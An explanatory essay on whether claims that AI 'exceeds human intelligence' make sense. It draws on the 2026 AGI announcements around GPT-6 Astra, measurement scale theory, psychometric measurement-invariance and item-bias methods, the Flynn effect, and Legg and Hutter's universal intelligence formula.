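# Does "exceeds human intelligence" compare minds in a well-defined way?

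## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

The claim that an AI system exceeds human intelligence supposes that a machine and a human both have some amount of the same thing, and that the machine has more of it. Such claims usually appear with the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several competing definitions and most often means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Two disciplines bear on whether the comparison makes sense. Measurement theory covers the conditions that must hold for "more" to have a meaning. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds and checks mental tests, has long dealt with the smaller problem of whether one test measures the same ability in two groups of people.

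### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra can use browsers, spreadsheets and other programs much as an office worker does. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he ended the briefing with the words quoted in that headline. Brockman had been more guarded before the announcement, telling Thompson (2026), in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, though in a sense the AGI era had already begun. 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*, reports these remarks in Chinese.

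On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, responded to the launch of Astra by posting "AGI has arrived" on X. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. The rest of Huang's post, which appears in full in Times of Oman's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), is mostly about the 100,000 or more Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next.

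AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man's statement contains a definition of AGI, a test for it or a threshold of evidence. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", no longer tied to any trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Brockman left readers to decide whether the model qualifies for them and gave his own view as "I think we're there."

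Huang's use of "AGI" has shifted. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts that he had already announced AGI in March 2026, citing popular AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

OpenAI has two definitions of AGI. Its charter, which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The other, which Constantin cites, is systems that are generally smarter than humans. Both are comparisons with "humans", and neither is precise enough for two careful people with the same facts to reach the same verdict on whether a system qualifies.

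### The form of the claim

"A exceeds B in intelligence" has the same grammar as "A is taller than B". There is some quantity *q*, A and B both have it, and *q*(A) > *q*(B). For height, everyone agrees what *q* is, and a tape measure works equally well on both parties. Intelligence is harder because *q* usually summarises many abilities and because "humans" are some eight billion people who differ from one another. Written out more fully, the claim is

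$$f\big(x_1(A,c),\dots,x_k(A,c)\big) > f\big(x_1(H,d),\dots,x_k(H,d)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are scores on *k* abilities, and *H* is the group of humans the machine is compared with. The machine takes the tests under conditions *c* and the humans under conditions *d*, and *f* is the rule that combines many scores into one. Saying only that a system is smarter than humans leaves four choices open: the quantity, the humans, the testing conditions and the rule for combining abilities.

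Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raises nearly the same questions about OpenAI's shorter definition in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026): "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asks about environments, conditions, tools and memory.

### Which quantity

People who argued over Astra often had different quantities in mind. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made "AGI" a rallying cry, has used the model and told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster. By his account, then, Astra exceeds him in speed but not in the range of things it can do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is concerned with how a system learns. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet and would learn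 better than people do from far less reading. By that standard, a model could answer every question in a test correctly and still fall short because it needed too much text to learn how.

Musser also distinguishes the level of a system's ability from its breadth. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were general but barely articulate. "Exceeds human intelligence" could refer to level, breadth or some mixture, and people now tend to use "AGI" without distinguishing the two.

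Psychometricians can't measure reasoning as directly as a clock measures speed, so they have to work backwards from answers. Their basic unit is the item, a single question or task in a test, such as "Which number comes next in 2, 4, 8, 16?" They usually want to learn about a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that they infer from patterns in the answers. If one child completes thirty number series of rising difficulty and another completes ten, the ability that presumably explains the difference is a latent variable.

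Many such abilities are correlated in people. Schoolchildren who do well on vocabulary tests, for example, also tend to do well at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes. A single latent variable that accounts for much of that tendency is called a general factor, and it is the closest thing in psychometrics to human intelligence as one quantity. But a general factor describes a population, because it is derived from correlations, which depend on differences between people. If all the members of a group had identical scores, there would be no correlations and therefore no general factor, however able they were.

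### Which humans, under which conditions

"Humans" in "smarter than humans" might mean the average adult, an expert in the task at hand, or the best person alive at it. Goertzel used himself as the comparison. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, used a child, telling Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. These are all legitimate human baselines. A human baseline is the performance, by stated people under stated conditions, with which one compares a system. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel says in Musser's article. There are many such levels, and a system can be above some of them and below others at the same time.

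"Humans" might also mean all of us together, which could refer to the best human score on each task or to what people can do by working together. Suppose the best chess player in the world scores 100 at chess and 40 at translation, and the best translator scores the reverse. A system that scores 90 on both beats each of them on average, 90 to 70. But it loses to an imaginary person with the best human score on each test, and it may well lose to the two specialists if they can divide the work between them. Institutions and companies divide work among many more people, so exceeding what they can do is much harder than exceeding any one of their employees.

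The same ambiguity affects the machine. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. AGI Society sensibly concludes that Astra may not be able to do alone what several systems have done together.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, in which a system explores small unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% when the testers connected it through their standard software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests. The higher score is a better guide to what the model can do with its maker's equipment,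 and the lower one to how it compares with rival models on equal terms, so the right score to compare with a human's depends on the purpose of the comparison. People also do better with more time, practice, pay that depends on the result, or a pencil. A comparison that lets the model use its tools but doesn't let people take notes therefore needs some justification.

### How to combine uneven abilities

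The rule *f* would not matter for a system that was better than people at everything, or worse at everything. But real AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, meaning that they are far above humans on some abilities and far below on others. A program that proves research theorems but fails at a task an eight-year-old finds trivial, as in Walsh's wager, would have a jagged profile.

The September statements and the reactions to them rely on several different rules, mostly unstated. Huang's remark to investors that AGI had arrived for certain tasks requires superiority on only *some* tasks. OpenAI's charter requires it on *most* economically valuable work. Walsh doubted that Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities. People applying these three rules could agree on every test result and still disagree about the verdict.

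Whether a system exceeds a person can depend heavily on the rule used to compare them. Suppose the system scores 9 and 2 out of ten on two abilities, and the person scores 5 on both.

| Rule | System | Person | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 9 | 5 | System |
| Plain average | 5.5 | 5 | System |
| Average with the second ability counting double | 4.3 | 5 | Person |
| Lowest single score | 2 | 5 | Person |

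The scores give no reason to prefer one row over another, so the choice has to come from a purpose or from values. Johnson objects to the charter on these grounds. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and that the definition ranks economic output above care, responsibility or ethical judgement. A change in the labour market could then alter whether a system is "generally intelligent" without any change in the system. Someone who cares mainly about the effect of AI on jobs may find that acceptable, but it is odd in an account of intelligence.

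### Order, distance and zero

Claims about machine intelligence also differ in strength. "Exceeds" is the weakest. Saying that a system will *vastly* exceed us, or that it will be many times as intelligent, requires more of the scale used to measure intelligence. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in 1946, and three of his types matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Replacing the numbers on such a scale with any others that keep the same order loses no information. An interval scale also has meaningful distances. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. The only changes that preserve an interval scale have the form $x \to ax + b$, with *a* positive, such as the conversion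 from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10; in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, where there is none of the quantity, and permits only a change of unit, $x \to ax$. Length and duration are measured on ratio scales, so one length can meaningfully be called twice another.

"Exceeds", then, requires only an order, while "vastly exceeds" also requires meaningful distances. Suppose a typical person scores 10 on some test, an expert 12 and a machine 20. The machine's lead over the expert looks four times as large as the expert's lead over the typical person. But if the scale is merely ordinal, we can relabel the three scores 10, 100 and 101, which puts the machine barely ahead of the expert. Both sets of numbers carry the same ordinal information, so that information cannot justify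 the word "vastly".

"Twice as intelligent" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, and no familiar test of intelligence has one. Makers of IQ tests set the average of a sample of people at 100 and fix the other scores by how far people fall from that average, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. The percentage of correct answers on a test has a true zero, but it isn't a true zero of ability, because someone who gets every item wrong on a hard test may still have plenty of ability. Ratio claims about machines are sound when they compare something like time. For example, OpenAI reports, in figures that Times of Oman repeats, that Astra took 47 per cent less time over a set of computer tasks than an earlier model.

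The type of scale also limits the choice of *f*. In the table above, the system won on the plain average, 5.5 to 5. If the first test is only ordinal, one may relabel its scores so that 9 becomes 6 while 5 stays 5. The averages are then 4 for the system and 5 for the person, so the person wins although neither performance has changed. Averaging several abilities therefore assumes that distances on each test are meaningful and that a point on one test can offset a point on another, even when the conclusion is only "exceeds".

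### Four answers

There are four main answers to whether a comparison between human and machine intelligence can meet these conditions. The first is that a common scale exists and a machine can rank above people on it. The second is that tests made for humans do not measure machines, so a machine's score is not evidence of the ability that the same score would indicate in a person. The third is that people and machines can be compared on separate abilities, such as arithmetic or translation, but not on an overall total. The fourth does not need a common scale. It holds that a system exceeds humans under any reasonable way of combining abilities if it is at least as good as they are on every ability and better on at least one, a relation called dominance. The dispute over a common scale is partly empirical, because psychometricians have a formal test of whether one scale fits two groups.

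## How psychometricians test whether one scale fits two groups

Psychometricians devised this test for groups of people, such as men and women or native speakers and immigrants. It checks for measurement invariance, the condition that people with the same latent ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, writes the condition as

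$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

Here *x* is a set of test scores, *w* is the latent ability, *v* is the group, and *F* is the distribution of the scores. In words, once an examiner knows someone's ability, also knowing their group does not help predict their scores.

The groups may still differ in ability. A bathroom scale is invariant between adults and children even though adults weigh more. It would stop being invariant if it added two kilograms to the reading of anyone under twelve.

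Meredith's definition covers the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. Suppose a college admits applicants who score above 120, and two applicants from different groups have the same ability, which earns a score of 110 on average. At that ability, scores have a standard deviation of 5 in the first applicant's group and 10 in the second's. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first applicant has about a 2 per cent chance of admission and the second about 16 per cent. Meredith counts this as unfair because equally qualified people have different chances depending on their group.

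A test is invariant only with respect to the particular groups being compared. Meredith points out that a test could be invariant between men and women, but not once the analyst also divides them by age. Evidence that a test works equally well for various groups of people therefore does not show that it works equally well for people and machines. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found a personality questionnaire that does not work equally well for both.

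### From a score back to an ability

To check the condition, psychometricians need a model of how ability produces scores. The usual one is a straight line:

$$y = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

The score *y* is usually for a subtest, a set of similar items such as a vocabulary test, and $\eta$ is the latent ability. The intercept $\tau$ is the score expected when the ability is at zero, which is set by convention, often at the average of one group. The loading $\lambda$ is how strongly the score rises with the ability. The error $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck, tiredness and any skill that only this subtest requires.

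Suppose a human and an AI system both score 1.2 on a subtest. Ignoring error, ability equals the score minus the intercept, divided by the loading. For humans the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1, so the human's ability is 1.2. For the AI the loading is 0.4, and its ability depends on the intercept.

| Test-taker | Score | Intercept | Loading | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
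| AI, if its intercept is 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| AI, if its intercept is 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The same scores put the AI's ability well above the human's if its intercept is 0, but slightly below if its intercept is 0.8. In the second case, two thirds of the AI's score comes from something other than the ability, perhaps an answer format that happens to suit it.

Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform bias in this model. If only the intercepts differ, the bias is uniform, and members of one group score lower than equally able members of the other by the same amount at every level of ability. If the loadings differ, the bias is non-uniform, so its size depends on the level of ability and it may even change direction.

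Nobody can work out an intercept and a loading from a single score. Analysts estimate them from several subtests that many members of each group have taken. The loadings come from the way scores vary together. If three subtests measure one ability, and the analyst sets the variance of that ability at 1, then the covariance of any two subtests is the product of their loadings. Three covariances are enough to recover all three loadings, for example

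$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(y_1,y_2)\,\mathrm{cov}(y_1,y_3)}{\mathrm{cov}(y_2,y_3)}$$

With covariances of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, the first loading is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. The calculation depends on differences between members of a group, so data from a single person or AI system are not enough.

### The four steps

Analysts test for invariance by fitting a series of models to both groups at once, a method known as multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Each model forces more parameters to be equal in the two groups than the one before. If a new restriction makes the model fit the data much worse, the analyst rejects that restriction.

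| Step | What the model holds equal | What analysts may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which subtests measure which abilities | The structure of abilities |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much ability varies within each group, and how it relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average ability |
| Strict | The variance of the errors as well | Observed scores, as evidence of ability alone |

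The configural step would fail if, for example, arithmetic word problems grouped with the other number subtests among native speakers but with the reading subtests among recent immigrants. The immigrants' scores on those problems would depend largely on how well they read the language, so there would be no single ability to compare. Even if the step succeeds, the loadings and intercepts may differ between the groups by any amount.

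If a scale passes the metric step, one more unit of ability adds the same number of points to a given subtest in both groups. An analyst can then compare how much ability varies in each group and how closely it is related to school grades. But one group might still score five points higher on every vocabulary test at the same level of ability, so the analyst can't yet compare the groups' averages.

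The scalar step deals with those extra points. Call the groups A and H, and their average abilities $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_H$. With equal loadings, the difference between their average scores on subtest *j* is

$$\bar y_{jA} - \bar y_{jH} = (\tau_{jA} - \tau_{jH}) + \lambda_j(\kappa_A - \kappa_H)$$

With ten subtests there are ten such equations. If the intercepts are free, the equations contain eleven unknowns, ten differences in intercept and one difference in ability, so any difference in ability is compatible with the data. If the intercepts are equal, the intercept differences drop out and only the difference in ability remains unknown. The gap between the groups on each subtest must then be proportional to the subtest's loading. For example, a subtest with a loading of 0.8 must have twice the gap of one with a loading of 0.4, and the data can contradict this prediction. Comparing group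 averages requires equal intercepts because only then are the gaps in scores tied to a gap in ability.

Meredith calls invariance up to this point strong factorial invariance. Strict factorial invariance also requires equal error variances, as in the example of the college applicants. Psychometricians disagree about whether comparing a construct across groups requires strict invariance. Wu, Li and Zumbo think it does, as do Wicherts and Dolan, because the error term includes skills specific to a subtest as well as luck. If its variance is larger in one group, the subtest may involve something in that group that it doesn't involve in the other. Many analysts accept the scalar step as sufficient for the narrower question of which group has the higher average ability.

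Judging whether a model fits "much worse" is partly a matter of convention. Chi-square, the basic measure, grows with the gap between the averages and covariances the model implies and those in the data. Each parameter the analyst forces to be equal adds a degree of freedom, and chi-square should rise by only about one for each if the restriction is true. Meredith gives an example with 12 cognitive tests that 86 women and 71 men took at about age 53. When he allowed the sexes to have different intercepts on some of the tests, chi-square was 143.27 with 129 degrees of freedom, an acceptable fit. When he required all sex differences to come from the underlying abilities, it rose by 47.78, to 191.05 with 137 degrees of freedom. If the intercepts were equal, a rise of more than 15.5 for those eight extra degrees of freedom would happen only one time in twenty.

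In a very large sample, even a trivial difference between groups produces a significant rise in chi-square, so analysts also look at indices that depend less on sample size. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and the comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the subtests are unrelated. Wicherts and Dolan use the common rules of thumb that a good model has an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95. Under another common rule, analysts reject a step if the CFI falls by more than 0.01. These cutoffs come from simulations with particular models and sample sizes, and two careful analysts can reach different conclusions about a borderline case.

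### A children's test that failed on the intercepts

Many researchers have claimed invariance without testing the intercepts. Wicherts reviewed 110 invariance studies that psychology journals published in 2005 and found intercept tests in only 27. Researchers claimed invariance in the abstracts of 69 studies, but he could rule out a difference in intercepts in only 16 of those.

Wicherts and Dolan show what this omission can hide by reanalysing data on the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. It has 12 subtests, which in their model measure four broad abilities. In 2004, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues had compared Dutch majority children with the children of immigrants. They checked individual items for bias, used school grades as an outside criterion, found equal loadings and concluded that there was "only little bias", but they did not test the intercepts.

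The reanalysis covered seven-year-olds, 196 from the majority and 131 of Moroccan or Turkish descent. The configural model fitted well, and requiring equal loadings improved the fit indices. Wicherts and Dolan next required equal error variances, which made the fit slightly worse, mainly because of one memory subtest. When they then required equal intercepts, the fit dropped sharply, and both the RMSEA and the CFI missed their cutoffs.

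Most of the bias came from three subtests, on which the immigrant children scored lower than equally able majority children. On Verbal Meaning, a vocabulary test, the groups differed by 2.26 standard deviations, much more than on the two other subtests of the same broad ability. A real gap in that ability would have produced the largest difference on the subtest with the highest loading, but Verbal Meaning had the lowest. A more likely explanation is that most of the immigrant children were not native speakers of Dutch. Learning Names used names from Dutch fairy tales, and Storytelling also depended heavily on language.

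Wicherts and Dolan estimate the total effect at 13.8 points on the test, or about 7 IQ points. That is a serious error for a child with an IQ near 70 or 85, the cutoffs the Dutch education ministry used to select children for special education. They do not conclude that the two groups are incomparable. Researchers can leave out the biased subtests or correct for them, provided the other subtests are sound.

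### Bias in single items

Analysts can also look for bias one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for one group than for another at the same overall ability. A lower success rate in one group isn't enough to show DIF, because that group may have lower overall ability. Analysts therefore have to compare people of the same ability, and they usually match them on total score.

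The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the odds of a right answer within each band. By convention one group is the reference group and the other the focal group, the one against which the analyst suspects bias. In band *k*, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of reference-group members who get the item right and wrong, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same for the focal group, and $N_k$ the total. The method combines the bands into a single odds ratio:

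$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and a ratio above 1 means that the item is harder for the focal group. Suppose that there are only two bands, with these results:

| Band | Reference: right | Reference: wrong | Focal: right | Focal: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 30 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| High scorers | 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

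Overall, 69 per cent of the reference group and 44 per cent of the focal group answer correctly. Part of that gap arises because the reference group has more high scorers, not because of the item. But within each score band, the reference group's odds of answering correctly are twice the focal group's, 1 against 0.5 among low scorers and 4 against 2 among high scorers. The combined odds ratio is therefore 2.

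To test whether such a ratio could be due to chance, the analyst compares the number of right answers in the reference group with the number expected if the item had no DIF:

$$\chi^2_{MH} = \frac{\big(\,|\sum_k A_k - \sum_k E(A_k)| - 0.5\,\big)^2}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(A_k)}$$

In the example this comes to 5.0, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The Educational Testing Service, the American organisation behind the GRE, measures the size of the effect on its own scale, $-2.35 \ln \alpha_{MH}$. An item is in class A (negligible) if the absolute value is less than 1 or the value is not significantly different from zero. It is in class C (large) if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and in class B (moderate) otherwise. The example item has a value of −1.63, but with only 250 test-takers the estimate is too imprecise for its absolute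 value to be significantly greater than 1, so the item is in class B. With the same proportions among 2,500 people, it would be in class C.

The Mantel-Haenszel method has a weakness with non-uniform bias. If an item favours the reference group among low scorers and the focal group among high scorers, the two effects can cancel out. Logistic regression can detect both kinds of bias. It models the probability *P* of a right answer from the total score *S* and the group *G*, coded 0 or 1:

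$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

The analyst fits the model with the score alone, then adds the group, then the product of the two. If the group improves the prediction, there is uniform DIF, and if the product improves it further, there is non-uniform DIF. Analysts usually measure the size of DIF by the increase in R², a measure of how well the model predicts answers. Two sets of cutoffs are in common use. Bruno Zumbo and Roland Thomas count an increase below 0.13 as negligible and one above 0.26 as large. Michael Jodoin and Mark Gierl put the limits at 0.035 and 0.070. An item with an increase of 0.10 thus has negligible DIF by the first standard and large DIF by the second, so readers need to know the cutoff to interpret a report of "large" DIF.

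Both methods use the total score as a stand-in for ability. Item response theory, a family of models for answers to single items, replaces it with a latent variable. In a common version, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *Item Response Theory*, the probability that someone of ability $\theta$ answers item *j* correctly is

$$P = \frac{\exp(d_j + a_j\theta)}{1 + \exp(d_j + a_j\theta)}$$

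The parameters $d_j$ and $a_j$ correspond to the intercept and the loading in the model for subtests. A group difference in $d_j$ alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in $a_j$ is non-uniform DIF.

### Anchor items and partial invariance

All these methods need an unbiased measure to match people on. If half the items in a test are unfair to a group, the total score is unfair too, and matching on it pairs members of that group with less able members of the other. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, treats this as a basic problem with the whole approach. Without knowing which items are fair, researchers can mistake a difference in ability for a bias in the items, or the reverse.

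Chen and colleagues note that one can shift or stretch the scale of the latent variable, adjust the item parameters to compensate, and leave the predicted answers unchanged. Within a single group, analysts fix the scale by convention, setting the average ability at 0 and its variance at 1. With two groups, they can do this for only one of them. To place the other group on the same scale, they need anchor items, which they assume are free of differential item functioning (DIF).

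Suppose that groups A and B take ten items of equal loading. Group A's log-odds of success are one unit higher on six items, and the groups do equally well on the other four. The groups may be equally able, with six items favouring A, or A may be more able by one unit, with four items biased against it. Both explanations predict the same answers, so testing more people would not help to choose between them. An analyst who anchors the scale on the four items will find the groups equally able, while one who anchors it on the six will find A more able.

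Analysts who have no known anchors usually assume that only a few items have DIF. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) applies this assumption by penalising each item modelled as biased, so that the model explains the data with as few biased items as possible. A simpler procedure is to flag suspicious items, drop them from the matching score and repeat the analysis until the list stops changing. For the ten items above, either approach would tend to favour the account with four biased items over the one with six.

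The assumption is reasonable for a test whose makers have tried out the items in both groups and removed the poor ones. It is harder to defend for a test written for people and then given to a machine, because a single feature such as the written format could affect most of the items. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), if some of the anchors have DIF themselves, analysts flag more of the unbiased items and miss more of the biased ones.

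The same reasoning applies to subtests. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, allow for a common scale under partial invariance, in which only some of the parameters are equal across the groups. The analyst uses the equal parameters to set the common scale and lets the others differ. Wicherts and Dolan did this by letting three intercepts differ on the Dutch children's test. They note that their estimate of 7 IQ points assumes the remaining nine subtests are unbiased. If those nine also put the immigrant children at a disadvantage, the true figure would be higher.

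### Advantages that look like ability

A test can be biased even when its intercepts and loadings appear equal across the groups. The scalar step requires score gaps between groups to be proportional to the loadings, so it won't detect an advantage that happens to raise every score in that proportion.

Take three subtests with loadings of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and two groups of equal ability. If one group gets an extra point on each subtest, the gaps are 1, 1 and 1, which are not proportional to the loadings, so the analyst can detect the bias. Now suppose that the extra points are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. In general, if an advantage adds $\lambda_j b$ to every subtest, the average score becomes

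$$\tau_j + \lambda_j\kappa + \lambda_j b = \tau_j + \lambda_j(\kappa + b)$$

The right-hand side is also the average score of an unbiased group whose average ability is higher by *b*. The two cases produce identical data, so a bigger sample or a better fit index would not distinguish them.

Something similar happens with loadings. If every loading in one group is 0.4 times what it is in the other, the data look just as they would if the loadings were equal and ability varied less in that group. This matters for the human and the AI that both scored 1.2. Suppose that on every subtest the human intercept is 0 and the human loading is $\lambda_j$, while the AI has a loading of $0.4\lambda_j$ and an intercept of $0.8\lambda_j$. An AI with an ability of 1.0 then has an expected score of

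$$0.8\lambda_j + 0.4\lambda_j \times 1.0 = 1.2\lambda_j$$

That is what a human with an ability of 1.2 would get on every subtest. If all the AI systems in the sample have the same parameters, the loadings and intercepts will appear equal, and the analyst will report a tie between this AI and the human, even though the AI is less able by construction. Invariance testing would detect the reversal in the earlier table only if the AI's parameters differed from the human ones by different proportions on different subtests.

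It is hard to say how often this happens. An exact match with the loadings would be a coincidence, but a rough match can be enough, since small departures go unnoticed in samples of ordinary size. A rough match could plausibly arise because subtests with high loadings are often the more complicated ones, where a group that understands instructions better, or has more practice with tests, could gain the most.

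An advantage that helps on every subtest, and helps most where ability matters most, may be ability itself or something else, such as familiarity with tests. Unlike real ability, familiarity should help less when the examiner changes the format and be of little use in other work. Hirschfeld and von Brachel, in a tutorial on the method, note that unless the construct relates to scores in the same way in both groups, a gap in average scores can come from a difference in the construct or in that relation. Passing a test of whether the scale fits both groups can't fully establish that the relation is the same, so experiments and performance outside the ability test must supply the remaining evidence. Failing is more decisive, because it shows that the gap in scores doesn't reflect ability alone.

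### The Flynn effect

Psychologists have already faced a claim that one large group exceeds another in intelligence. Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, often by about three points a decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Someone with an average score today would have scored well above average by the standards of the 1930s, so the average person today seems considerably more intelligent than the average person of two or three generations ago.

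That conclusion requires the tests to be invariant between generations. They might not be. Schoolchildren may have become more used to timed tests, and a word in a vocabulary test may have become common or gone out of use. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, put the matter to the test with five sets of data, three of them new and two from earlier studies by others:

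| Test or study | Cohorts |
|---|---|
| Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, Netherlands | 1967 and 1999 |
| Differential Aptitude Test, Netherlands | 1984 and 1995 |
| RAKIT, Netherlands | 1982 and 1993 |
| Must, Must and Raudik (2003), Estonia | 1930s and 1990s |
| Teasdale and Owen (2000), Denmark | 1988 and 1998 |

They ran multi-group factor analyses on each and concluded that invariance between cohorts was "untenable". Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, so people of equal ability from different cohorts could expect different scores on the biased ones.

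Suppose four subtests have equal loadings, and between two generations the average score rises by 2 points on three of them and by 10 on the fourth. The average gain across the four is 4 points. But a rise in the common ability would have lifted all four equally, so if the first three subtests are sound, it accounts for only 2 of those points. The fourth subtest's other 8 points come from something specific to it. An analyst who looked only at the total would overstate the gain in ability by a factor of two. If scores on the fourth subtest had fallen instead, the total would have understated the gain.

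Wicherts and colleagues undermined the inference from higher scores to a correspondingly higher level of the abilities that the tests are supposed to measure. They did not show that later generations are no more intelligent, or that the gains in scores are unreal, since people did get more answers right. Some of the gain may be in those abilities, and researchers can estimate how much if they have enough unbiased subtests, but not from the raw difference in IQ between 1967 and 1999.

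Flynn doubted that a general factor could predict how scores would change over time. His lecture *Beyond the Flynn Effect* draws an analogy with athletics. Athletes who are above average in one of ten events tend to be above average in the rest, so one could extract a general factor of athletic ability, with a higher loading for the 100 metres than for the 1,500 metres, which needs endurance that the other events mostly don't. That factor might be good at predicting which athletes of the same generation will do well, but it would be a mistake to expect all ten events to improve together from one generation to the next. Coaches could improve sprint training for decades, for example, without making anyone faster over 1,500 metres. The factor reflects how performances correlate among athletes at one time, and it doesn't distinguish events that depend on the same physical skills from events that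 merely tend to have the same winners.

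## The view that humans and machines share one scale

A single scale for every possible mind needs a definition of intelligence that does not depend on human tests. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this definition into a formula that assigns one number to any agent.

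### Universal intelligence

In this framework, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing the number of heads. The best strategy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can be put in this form.

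The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | One environment |
| $E$ | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| $V_\mu^\pi$ | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| $K(\mu)$ | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
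| $2^{-K(\mu)}$ | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of description |

The sum covers infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

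Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits, so their weights were 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A generalist that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 in them has a universal intelligence of about 0.225. A specialist that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 has about 0.038. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to score low for the same reason. Chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else, so it would rank below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

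The formula applies to people as well as machines because it does not depend on how an agent works inside. An agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter say it could be "even a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". If one accepts the definition, it settles several of the choices that "smarter than humans" leaves open. The quantity measured is expected reward, and abilities are combined in a weighted sum. The scale also has a true zero, the score of an agent that earns no reward anywhere, so "twice as intelligent" would have a meaning. Only the choice of humans and the testing conditions would remain open.

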